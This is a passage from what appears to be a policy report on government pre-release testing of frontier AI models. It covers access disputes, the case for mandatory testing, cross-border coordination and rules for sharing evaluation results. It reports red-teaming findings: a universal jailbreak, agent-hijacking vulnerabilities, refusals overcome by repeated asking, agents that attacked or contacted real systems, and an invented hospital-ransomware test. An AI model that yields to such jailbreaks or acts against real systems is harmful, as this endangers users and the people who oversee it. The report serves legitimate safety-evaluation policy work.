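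Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is known to have missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also mentions Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld them. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, in the week of its release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the report and says that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Other accounts call it a request, and no written order is public. The request could have prompted the restriction only if the White House had made it by the end of August, because Anthropic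 released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story.

Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its access before release, and said that the UK had worked closely with the US to secure this. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

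| What happened | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at first | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete |
| The White House asked the companies to wait | Unnamed American and British officials, through the press |
| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Nobody on the record |
| AISI will keep its early access | Narayan, on the record |
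| The White House withdrew its request | The Telegraph; The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the companies |

A reasonable argument for the American position is that a model able to find software flaws gives its first users a head start, so a government may want to patch its own systems before anyone else has the model. This argument is weaker as a reason to keep the model from AISI, which would be looking for holes in safeguards that also protect Americans. A review after launch can still find those holes, but attackers may have found them by then.

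### What the tests have caught

Developers have described several problems that they had missed and government institutes found. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the vulnerabilities let an intruder take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured a safeguard after government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many kinds of harmful request.

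These improvements are real, and all concern safeguards, which a company can fix in days without cancelling its launch. It is much harder to say how often a finding has delayed a release or changed a model's abilities. AISI and the companies publish no count of the problems found, the fixes made or the recommendations ignored. Most of what is known comes from the developers, who have an interest in showing that cooperation works, and from ministers defending the voluntary system.

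When a developer refuses, the institute has little recourse. In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that AISI had been unable to get some companies' models before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley summit. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused. Naming might work on a company that cares about its reputation in Britain, but it would not have helped in September 2026, when the objection reportedly came from the developer's home state. Two months earlier, the House of Commons science committee had warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access (quoted in Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

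### Whether the law should require access

The British government has for some time been undecided about whether to make testing mandatory. In July 2025 a minister answered a question about mandatory testing by promising AI legislation. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told lawmakers that testing might stay voluntary even though the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to an undated MLex report. A statute can secure an institute's existence and budget without requiring companies to deal with it. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed tests in which their models attacked real systems, Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing if existing mechanisms failed, as UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* reports.

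Narayan argues for waiting on the grounds that the voluntary system works. He told MPs in July that no country he knew of, at least outside the United States, had early access because of a statute, and that AISI had it "as a result of capability, not statute". His first point is weaker now, because since August the European Commission has been able to order an evaluation and fine a company that obstructs it. The Commission has yet to show that these powers get its officials access to a model before release.

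His second point reflects a fear that compulsion would make companies less helpful. A statute can require a company to provide a model, but it is harder to write one that gets testers the half-finished classifiers, unusual configurations and engineers' time that Anthropic has volunteered. A company's lawyers might advise it to hand over only what the law lists. No country has compelled testing for long enough to show whether this would happen, though banks and drug companies still talk to regulators who can punish them.

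The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, wants a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access for testing, set conditions for release and step in when it finds harm. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute complains that AISI has excellent technical staff but no connection to regulatory action. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, favours a narrow law on frontier safety but thinks AISI should not become a regulator, because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. The two proposals are fairly compatible, because AISI could go on testing by agreement while a separate regulator used its legal power only against companies that refuse.

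Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a testing requirement covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access, a question raised in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The July incidents all involved agents, so a law that covered only the base model would miss much of the danger.

Even a well-drafted law might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. A British duty would most naturally apply to models offered in the UK, and Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. If the law had applied, it would have given Anthropic a good reason to turn down an informal request from the White House. But the White House could have responded with an export control, and Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, would then have had to break either British or American law.

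## What a country can and cannot achieve alone

The clash that a British testing law might have caused over Mythos 5.1 is an example of conflicting rules. People who call for international coordination on AI often treat conflicting rules, cross-border harm and duplicated testing as one problem, but each needs a different remedy.

Harm from AI can cross borders. For example, a model built in one country can help a criminal in a second country attack a hospital in a third. Safety work in any of the three also protects people in the other two, who don't pay for it, so each government is tempted to leave the work to someone else. Governments therefore need commitments from each other to act, and a way to check that those commitments are being kept.

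When several governments run nearly the same test on the same model, they waste money and the time of engineers who are hard to hire, and the developer has to support every round. Governments can avoid this duplication by sharing methods and results. They can do so without a treaty because every government that joins saves money, but they need to trust each other's work.

A company can comply with most differing national rules at the same time. If it must report an incident within 72 hours in one country and 15 days in another, it can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Laws conflict when obeying one means breaking another. One government then has to grant an exemption, or the two have to agree on whose law comes first, because better tests would not resolve the conflict.

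### Why each country waits for the other

Some made-up numbers show why harm that crosses borders is the hardest of these problems. Suppose two countries each have a frontier developer. If a country requires tests of its own developer's model, it bears a cost of 3 in staff, computing and delayed releases. The tests make both countries safer, which is worth 2 to each. One country's results look like this:

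| | The other country requires tests | The other country doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It requires tests | 2 + 2 − 3 = +1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| It doesn't | +2 | 0 |

A government does better by 1 if it waits, whatever the other country does. It gets +2 instead of +1 if the other country requires tests, and 0 instead of −1 if it doesn't. The other government reasons the same way, so neither requires tests and both get 0, although both would have got +1 if they had both required them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

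A promise to test isn't enough, because each country would gain 1 by breaking it. An agreement can hold if each country can see when the other stops testing and can respond in a way that makes the other lose more than 1, such as closing a market or withholding its own test results.

The result changes if the home state gains more than the host state. Suppose only the home state has a developer, and a test is worth 4 to the home state and 2 to the host state. The home state gets 4 − 3 = +1 by acting alone, so it tests, and the host state gets +2 without testing. But the home state will design the test for its own needs. The American review set up in June covers only hacking, so a host state worried about biological weapons gets little from it.

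A home state may also gain less from a test, for instance if it fears losing its industry's lead. Suppose a test is worth 1 to the home state and 4 to the host state, and running it leaves the home state with a net loss of 2. The host state could offer between 2 and 4 in return, perhaps in computing power or access to its market, and both would be better off.

Now suppose that both countries value a test at 2 again, and that one test of one model tells both of them everything they need. If each runs it separately, each gets 2 − 3 = −1. If they split the cost, each gets 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, and neither has a reason to pull out, because the test would then not happen. This is why duplicated testing is easier to solve. (A home state that valued the test at 4 would run it anyway, and the host could refuse to pay. The home state's remedy would be to keep the results to itself.)

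Real governments don't know these numbers. Chatham House says the costs of failing to govern AI are still poorly understood. A government that underestimates how much it would benefit from a test may skip it, even if the test would have been worth running without other countries.

### The case for national control

Democratic accountability is probably the best reason to keep decisions national. Whether a model is safe enough for hospitals depends on how much risk people will accept for better care, and reasonable people disagree about that. Voters can remove a government that gets it wrong, but not the head of a foreign institute. This argument doesn't cover harm abroad, however, because people in other countries who suffer from a model can't vote out the officials who allowed it.

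National testers also know their own law and language. A chatbot that refuses to help with a scam in English might agree in Amharic, or it might give tenants in Osaka legal advice that is correct under Ohio law but not Japanese law. A foreign institute has little reason to check for such failures. Local knowledge matters much less for hacking, because a flaw in widely used software is the same everywhere.

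Different national rules also let governments learn from one another. Stauffacher compares this variety to federalism and says it produces evidence about which approaches work. If the EU's inspections uncover dangers that California's disclosure rules miss, other countries can copy the EU. But this works only if somebody records the results in comparable form. Some experiments also can't be reversed, such as letting a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, which puts people in every country at risk.

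A security agency can test a model against weaknesses in its own country's systems, or against intelligence it would never show an ally. That justifies keeping the test secret, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the conclusion, since an ally can use a warning about a model without seeing the test questions.

Having several independent testing institutes is safer than relying on one. If every country used the same testers, every country would miss the problems those testers missed, and anyone who wanted a favourable result would need to pressure only one body. AISI's trouble in September shows how easily one institute can lose access. But ten institutes running the same public benchmark would all miss whatever that benchmark fails to test, and a country without skilled testers adds no protection.

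### What 24 countries have in place

Many countries are in that position, judging by the November 2026 survey by Qiao and colleagues. The researchers used public records to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, including the United States, China and Ethiopia. One question, for example, was whether the law requires developers to report near misses. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators in six areas and graded each country on each indicator as S (the highest), A, B, C or D. They treat an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". They counted laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as enforcement from January 2024 onwards.

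| Indicator | Countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring for signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | More than half |
| Safety research | Nearly half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Red-teaming and tests of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
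| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling deployment | About a fifth |

The 24 countries were strongest on institutions and weakest on technical safety and evaluation, verification of what companies do, and accountability, which includes responsibility for agents and open-weight models. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the other 11. Most of these governments can therefore write a standard for frontier models, but only a minority can test whether a model meets it.

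Some of the low figures partly reflect the grading. To get an S or an A for controlling deployment, a country must have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with strong powers but no occasion to use them scores badly. The researchers also recorded a "no" whenever they found no public evidence, which lowers the grades of secretive governments. However, they credited the EU's laws separately to France, Germany and Italy, which raises the figures.

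It also matters that Chinese institutions were grading their own country alongside its rivals. Most of the writing group came from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, with staff of the World Internet Conference. One of its three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at Cambridge. The group publishes the criteria for each grade, so others can repeat the work, and gives no overall scores or rankings.

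### The case for coordination

As in the payoff example, countries acting separately may skip tests that would leave all of them better off. If the survey is right that fewer than 40% of countries can do serious red-teaming, the others must use somebody else's results or go without. When testers in one country find a new jailbreak, regulators everywhere can use the warning immediately.

Coordination could also give middle-sized countries some leverage over the home states. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that American developers depend on a chip supply chain that runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and on foreign customers and British testing expertise. The US government can ignore one of these countries more easily than all of them together. In the payoff example, a host state would offer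 this leverage in return for a test.

Such a group would be hard to hold together. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a June 2026 workshop, warns that Washington could break up a coalition by making separate deals with its members. A country may also be able to use its leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

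The argument for coordination is weakest where it depends on the United States and China, the two main home states of frontier developers. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. It suggests that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. It also warns that agreements by consensus tend to settle on whatever the least willing member will accept. Such an agreement could leave people worse off than separate national rules if stricter countries then felt free to relax their own.

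This pessimism is well founded for binding limits on developers, but much less so for avoiding duplicated testing, because institutes from several countries have already run joint tests without a treaty.

### How other governments read the June export controls

When the United States cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, other governments mostly took it as a sign that they depended on Washington, rather than that AI models had become dangerous enough to need joint oversight.

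Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody but said it would be wrong to "just accept this" and not "build out and diversify", according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug infrastructure they control. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain's own AI capability was the central question for national security.

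European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the new models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns", that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that "Europe is better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak. She also warned against building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight.

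Governments then tried to regain access to the models. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The EU also had to negotiate with the White House, since Anthropic could not restore access on its own. At the G7 summit in Evian, leaders discussed letting a few "trusted partners" use the models, according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One of them said the partners could be countries or companies.

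Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks the talk of an American "kill switch" aimed at Europe was mistaken. His *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials wanted the models offline for everyone and used export control because it was the only legal tool they had ready. The order singled out foreigners because export control works by nationality. Christakis also sees some irony in the complaints, since restricting a model because someone has got round its safeguards is the kind of safety measure Europe has championed.

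This account of the motive is convincing, and it fits the report that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. Christakis accepts that it doesn't remove the worry about dependence. One government took a model away from the whole world at short notice and without consulting its allies. The order also shut out French engineers defending hospitals, while its wording didn't cover American criminals.

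AI Frontiers judged that the immediate damage to Europe was small, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and few European public services relied on the newest models. The political effect may last longer. The Stanford memo says that debates on AI sovereignty rarely centre on large shared dangers such as cyberattacks or rogue agents, and that the June episode strengthened the focus on dependence. A government that fears being cut off has good reason to spend on computing power and domestic models, though neither would show whether a foreign model is safe.

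### How open-weight models limit a national gate

Barring a dangerous closed model from a country's market may work only for a while, because people may soon be able to download an open-weight model that can do much the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open models take to catch up. The institute tested open and closed models on the same hacking tasks, found the closed model that each open one roughly matched, and counted the months between their release dates.

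One part of the test had 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty. Tasks at the hardest level would usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

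The other part used cyber ranges, including the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when it was released. The headline figure of four to seven months is therefore fair for GLM-5.2 but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

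AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the tasks because it has only a few ranges. When a model gets stuck partway through one, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI did little elicitation (the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out a model's full ability), so the open models may be somewhat better than they looked. A separate Lyptus Research study, described by The Decoder, used 291 tasks and put the lag at about 5.7 months. The agreement makes the estimate more credible, at least for hacking.

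The open models were also cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek. The open models' safeguards were weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI's testers just asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

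A national gate can therefore give companies and hospitals with early access to the best closed models a few months, enough time to fix many of their weak points. If open models had continued to trail closed ones by the same lag, one as good as Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would have appeared between August and November. AISI cautions that its results can't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* described Chinese models as unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, but said they reportedly did most of what Fable 5 does.

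AISI also measures the lag from the day a closed model is released. If developers keep their best models in-house, open models may be further behind those models than AISI's figure suggests.

After a model's weights are released openly, a government can still tell its hospitals and banks not to use the model, and most will obey, but criminals won't. Only the developer's home country is well placed to stop the release, and for many leading open models that country is China. China objects to showing outsiders confidential weights, which is a serious obstacle to joint testing before release.

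### Coordinating only where national systems collide

Some proposals would create a global AI agency. Stauffacher, writing for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, wants something narrower. In this view, governments make coordination harder than it needs to be by trying to govern AI as a whole, when they need to agree only where their national systems collide. The proposal has three layers:

- binding rules for a few extreme dangers, namely loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm
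- voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared test methods and a common format for incident reports
- full national freedom over everything else, including content, data, procurement and industrial policy

Stauffacher models AI oversight on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on shared standards, such as extra capital requirements, for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left other banking rules to each country. They identified those banks by size and by judging how much other institutions depended on them. For AI, Stauffacher would combine a compute threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations with evidence of capabilities well beyond those of earlier models.

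The binding rules would address harm that crosses borders, and the voluntary cooperation would reduce duplicated testing. Keeping the binding part small also makes it easier for rivals to accept. But the binding rules would cover only models that meet both the compute and the capability criteria. DeepSeek's V3 took well under a tenth of the lower compute figure, so a model trained with as little compute would be exempt even if it were very good at hacking. Stauffacher wants regular reviews of the threshold because compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Since open models are only months behind on hacking, it would be safer to apply the rules based on capability alone.

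The proposal is less helpful when national rules conflict. Export controls and national testing laws both seem to belong to the layer of national freedom, so the proposal would not help a developer that Britain orders to hand over a model and the United States orders to withhold it. The two governments would still need to agree on which order takes precedence.

Stauffacher expects most countries to reject binding rules unless they also get access to the technology, for example through shared computing centres and help with adapting open models. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set the precedent by offering countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on weapons. Many developing countries feel that the nuclear powers never fully kept their side of the bargain. An American promise of access would face similar doubts, especially after June. According to the Stanford memo, many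 countries don't currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner.

Technical cooperation can begin before that bargain is reached. Stauffacher recommends starting now on common standards for evaluations, incident reports and model documentation, through the network of AI institutes and existing standards bodies. Governments have a direct reason to join, because they may not have to pay for tests that another country has already done well.

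## What evaluation results contain and how they can cross borders

A government that wants to use another country's test results needs to know how the testers ran the test, which a score doesn't show. By the end of a test, an institute has a file on the model that covers everything from the reason for testing it to the institute's opinion of the result. The institute could publish some of this file, but other parts could help a criminal attack a hospital or would spoil the test for anyone who wanted to run it again.

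### The parts of an evaluation file

| Part of the file | Whom a leak could harm | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Usually nobody; sometimes the state, if the purpose reveals a weakness in its defences | Everyone who reads the result |
| Model version and settings | The developer, before release | Anyone checking that the result applies to the model on their market |
| Test items | Possible victims, if the items contain dangerous knowledge; the institute, which loses a usable test | Institutes that will rerun the test |
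| Elicitation method | Possible victims, since attackers could use it too | Institutes judging whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing |
| Transcripts | The developer, and any outsiders who appear in them | Evaluators checking the grading |
| Scores | The developer, through its reputation | The public, customers and regulators |
| Vulnerabilities found | Users and possible victims, until someone fixes them | Whoever can fix them, and institutes testing similar models |
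| The developer's fixes | The developer and its users, if attackers learn how to get round them | Regulators deciding whether the old result still holds |
| The evaluator's judgement | The institute, through its relations with the developer | Officials without testers of their own |

Without the version and settings, a foreign regulator can't tell whether a result describes the model that people in its country are using. According to the MP Charlie Maynard, even AISI couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5.

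The elicitation method shows how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's capabilities. AISI's scores for the Chinese open-weight models, for example, may be too low because it did little elicitation.

Transcripts record what the model wrote and did during the test. A second evaluator can use them to check whether the first one graded fairly. But they are long, and they can contain information about people who never agreed to take part. In AISI's July incident, for example, an agent wrote to the maintainers of a real software project.

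### Canada's three levels of disclosure

Canada's AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators decide what to share according to who will receive it, which is known as tiered disclosure. Its guidance, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, belongs to a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links the government institutes. It describes three audiences:

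- The public gets enough to understand the result, but nothing that would help someone misuse the model.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent overseers, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls.
- The developer, or whoever runs the system, may get detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, in order to fix them.

Evaluators should be open by default. At a minimum, they should disclose the purpose and method of the evaluation, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. An institute that used computing power set aside by the developer, as Anthropic has offered American testers, would need to disclose that.

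One of the institute's three reasons for withholding material is that some test sets contain dangerous knowledge, such as worked answers on making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Instead of publishing these sets, evaluators can explain how they built and checked them, perhaps with a few made-up examples.

Attack methods are also dangerous to publish. A complete account of a jailbreak test would give the public "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". Even if evaluators leave out the prompts, they need to consider what the rest of the report reveals, because a skilled reader might work out the technique from it.

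The remaining reason is contamination. Questions that appear on the internet tend to end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because the answers were in that data. Evaluators can plant a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps detect the leak, but they can't reliably keep public material out of training. The institute recommends keeping part of each test set secret. If a model does much better on the published part than on the secret part, it was probably trained on the published questions. Experts still disagree about how much to withhold. The institute thinks the secret part has to be large, since a developer can use released questions to generate similar training material.

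Contamination is a reason to keep secret test questions from the developer in particular, so the developer shouldn't automatically get everything a trusted government gets. The developer needs the full jailbreak, while a partner institute may need the questions but not the design of the developer's filters. Keeping the questions secret is hard when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the company could log them. The European Commission can forbid logging, but an institute that tests by consent has to negotiate that restriction.

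The guidance cites Network members as an example of trusted recipients but leaves each evaluator to decide who else qualifies. A health ministry in a country with no institute might need a warning as much as any member, but it could easily receive only the public version.

### An invented hacking test

Suppose an institute tests Larkfield 4, an unreleased model from an invented company, to find out whether the model could carry out a ransomware attack on a hospital with little human help. The institute builds a practice hospital network, where a full attack takes 24 steps, and sets 60 shorter hacking tasks. With its filters off, the model completes the attack in 4 of 10 runs and solves 41 of the 60 tasks. With the filters on, it refuses to help until the testers find a jailbreak that works on 45 of 50 harmful requests. The company trains a new filter, and in a retest the jailbreak works on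 2 of 50.

| | Public | Trusted governments | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the model could attack a hospital network | The same, plus any intelligence behind the question | The same as the public |
| Version and settings | The version, and whether filters were on | All settings | All settings |
| Test items | Number and type, with a made-up example | The network and tasks, for institutes that will rerun them | Type of task, but not the 60 tasks themselves |
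| Elicitation | A general description | The full method | What it needs to repeat the failures |
| Transcripts | None | Selected runs, without names | Runs that show the jailbreak |
| Scores | 4 of 10 and 41 of 60, with margins of error | Results for each step and task | Results for each step |
| Jailbreak | That the testers found one | How it works | How it works, with all 50 requests |
| Fix | That the new filter stops most attempts | Retest results, and the filter's design if the developer agrees | Retest results |
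| Judgement | A short conclusion | The full reasoning, with any doubts | Findings and suggested fixes |

The developer should get the jailbreak at once. The public account can wait until the new filter works, since just knowing that a jailbreak exists encourages people to look for it. Trusted governments also need the jailbreak early, because it may work on other models that their hospitals already use.

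Suppose that in one run the model broke into the practice network through an unknown flaw in a real remote-access program that the testers had installed there. Only the program's maker can write the patch, but that company is neither a trusted government nor the developer of the AI model, so none of the three levels clearly includes it. The institute should tell the company first. It may be a mistake to tell even a friendly government first, because security agencies sometimes keep such flaws secret to use them.

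### Legal obstacles to sharing

The Canadian guidance is advice and gives nobody a legal right to share anything. Before sending the trusted-government version abroad, the institute has to check its agreement with the developer, which may restrict who can see the results. A memorandum like AISI's isn't enforceable in court, although a separate confidentiality contract may be. An institute that broke either one could lose access to the developer's next model, which is probably a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit.

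Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner has tried to keep it secret. The institute produced the scores itself, but the developer owns the design of the new filter. In the United States, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority may be committing a crime under the Trade Secrets Act.

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* governs information that officials obtain under the Act. It has applied since August 2025 under *Article 113*, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change it. Officials and others involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets (including source code), inspections, legal proceedings, security interests and classified information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer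 need it. If a foreign institute asked for transcripts a year after a test, the Commission might already have deleted them.

Article 78 allows the Commission and EU governments to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the AI Basic Act, would seem to qualify. AISI might not, since the British government set it up as "not a regulator", and the American CAISI has no power over developers either. Two of the most experienced testing institutes may therefore be unable to receive a confidential EU file directly. A court could interpret "regulatory authorities" broadly enough to include them, or the Commission could make an arrangement with a British or American regulator instead.

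A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. Rivals can copy a design once it is published, but letting an official bound to secrecy read it carries much less risk. The criticism is fair when applied to the general duty of confidentiality in Article 78. But that article also provides for confidential exchange, and Article 91 requires providers to supply information the Commission requests, so a company can't refuse just by saying that its design is secret.

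Classification applies to material that a government has declared secret. If the hospital test drew on intelligence about a hostile state's methods, the institute might have to classify the tasks. Only people with security clearance could then read them on secure computers, and the developer's engineers might never see them. The NSA's benchmark for hacking ability is classified, so American results are likely to raise this problem.

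Intelligence agencies usually share material on the condition that the receiver asks before passing it on, a rule called originator control. This makes the sender more willing to share, but it can delay a warning. If American testers told AISI about a jailbreak that also works on a model in German hospitals, AISI would, under this rule, have to ask Washington before telling Berlin. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires consulting the authority that supplied the information, but only for certain high-risk systems that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use. To apply originator control to information about a frontier model, the EU and its partner would have to write it into their own arrangement.

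Once a file reaches a public body in another country, people can request it under that country's freedom-of-information law. British law exempts commercial secrets and information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, but officials have to justify using an exemption, and a tribunal can overrule them. Courts and parliamentary committees may also demand papers. The receiving body can therefore promise to resist disclosure, but it can't guarantee that the file will stay confidential.

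### Four channels for sharing

The simplest way to share results across borders is with the developer's consent, which removes the contractual and trade-secret obstacles but doesn't declassify anything. An institute can ask for a waiver for a single file, but it would do better to name its partner institutes in the testing agreement, before either side knows the result. A company that decides afterwards can approve the flattering results and refuse the rest. Its home government may also press it to refuse, as the White House reportedly did in September over AISI's access to new models.

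Institutes can also sign memorandums with each other. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes an agreement between Australia and the UK to share information about new capabilities, risks and good testing practice. The Australian Government says its memorandum with Canada covers information about risks, methods, tools and evaluations. Such agreements help officials know whom to call and what the other side expects, but they don't override contracts or secrecy laws.

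Intelligence channels already have secure computers, security-cleared staff and rules on passing information on. The best known is Five Eyes, the partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These channels suit urgent warnings, but a regulator may struggle to act on what it receives through them. In an EU case, for example, a secret finding is of little use because officials have to let the company's outside lawyers and experts see most of the file.

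A statutory gateway is a law that allows officials to give confidential information to specified foreign bodies on stated conditions. The clause on foreign regulators in Article 78 is an example. A gateway protects officials who share information properly and lets legislators set the conditions. AISI has no statute of its own, so it has no gateway written for its work.

### The UK-Canada partnership

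Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI safety on 13 October 2026, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was visiting London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Foreign interest in AISI's work had grown since its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

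Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments plan to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, and to work together on security standards. They also plan to improve how they share information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

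If AISI had run the Larkfield test, it could discuss the design of the practice network in the regular exchanges and send the jailbreak through a Five Eyes channel. But the announcement contains no confidentiality terms and doesn't mention developers' consent to sharing. Existing security agreements between the two countries may supply the terms for classified material, but only the developer could give consent. For now, the partnership looks more useful for sharing methods and urgent warnings than complete files on unreleased models.

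### Securities regulators

Regulators in other fields have exchanged confidential files for decades. For example, a securities regulator pursuing an insider trader can request bank records from another country under the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. The request must be in writing and include the facts, the purpose, the laws that someone may have broken and any special precautions.

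The receiver may use the records only for that purpose or a closely related one, such as a prosecution, and needs the sender's consent for anything else. It must keep them confidential. If it faces a legally enforceable demand for them, it has to tell the sender before complying and claim whatever exemptions it can.

The sender can refuse if helping would break its own law, or on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", among other reasons, but it must explain why. It can't refuse just because the conduct under investigation would be legal in its own country.

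The memorandum isn't legally binding, but a regulator that wants to join must fill in a questionnaire about its legal powers and attach the relevant laws. A team of other regulators then verifies the answers. A regulator that lacks the required powers has to get them from its legislature first. A member can leave on 30 days' notice, but it must keep protecting whatever it has received.

The AI institutes could copy the limits on use and the check on new members fairly easily. They would find it harder to copy the duty to obtain documents from companies at another member's request, since neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to hand over anything. The national-interest exception is also a bigger problem for AI. It should rarely block a request for a trader's bank records, but a government could apply it to almost any serious hacking test. Leaks could also do wider harm, because anyone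 can use a leaked jailbreak, while a leaked bank record mainly harms the people named in it.

### Medicines agencies

The EU and the United States have exchanged confidential information about medicines since 2003. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Confidentiality arrangements* lists drug applications, inspection reports and data on side effects among the material exchanged. Since 2009, the EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have posted liaison officials in each other's offices.

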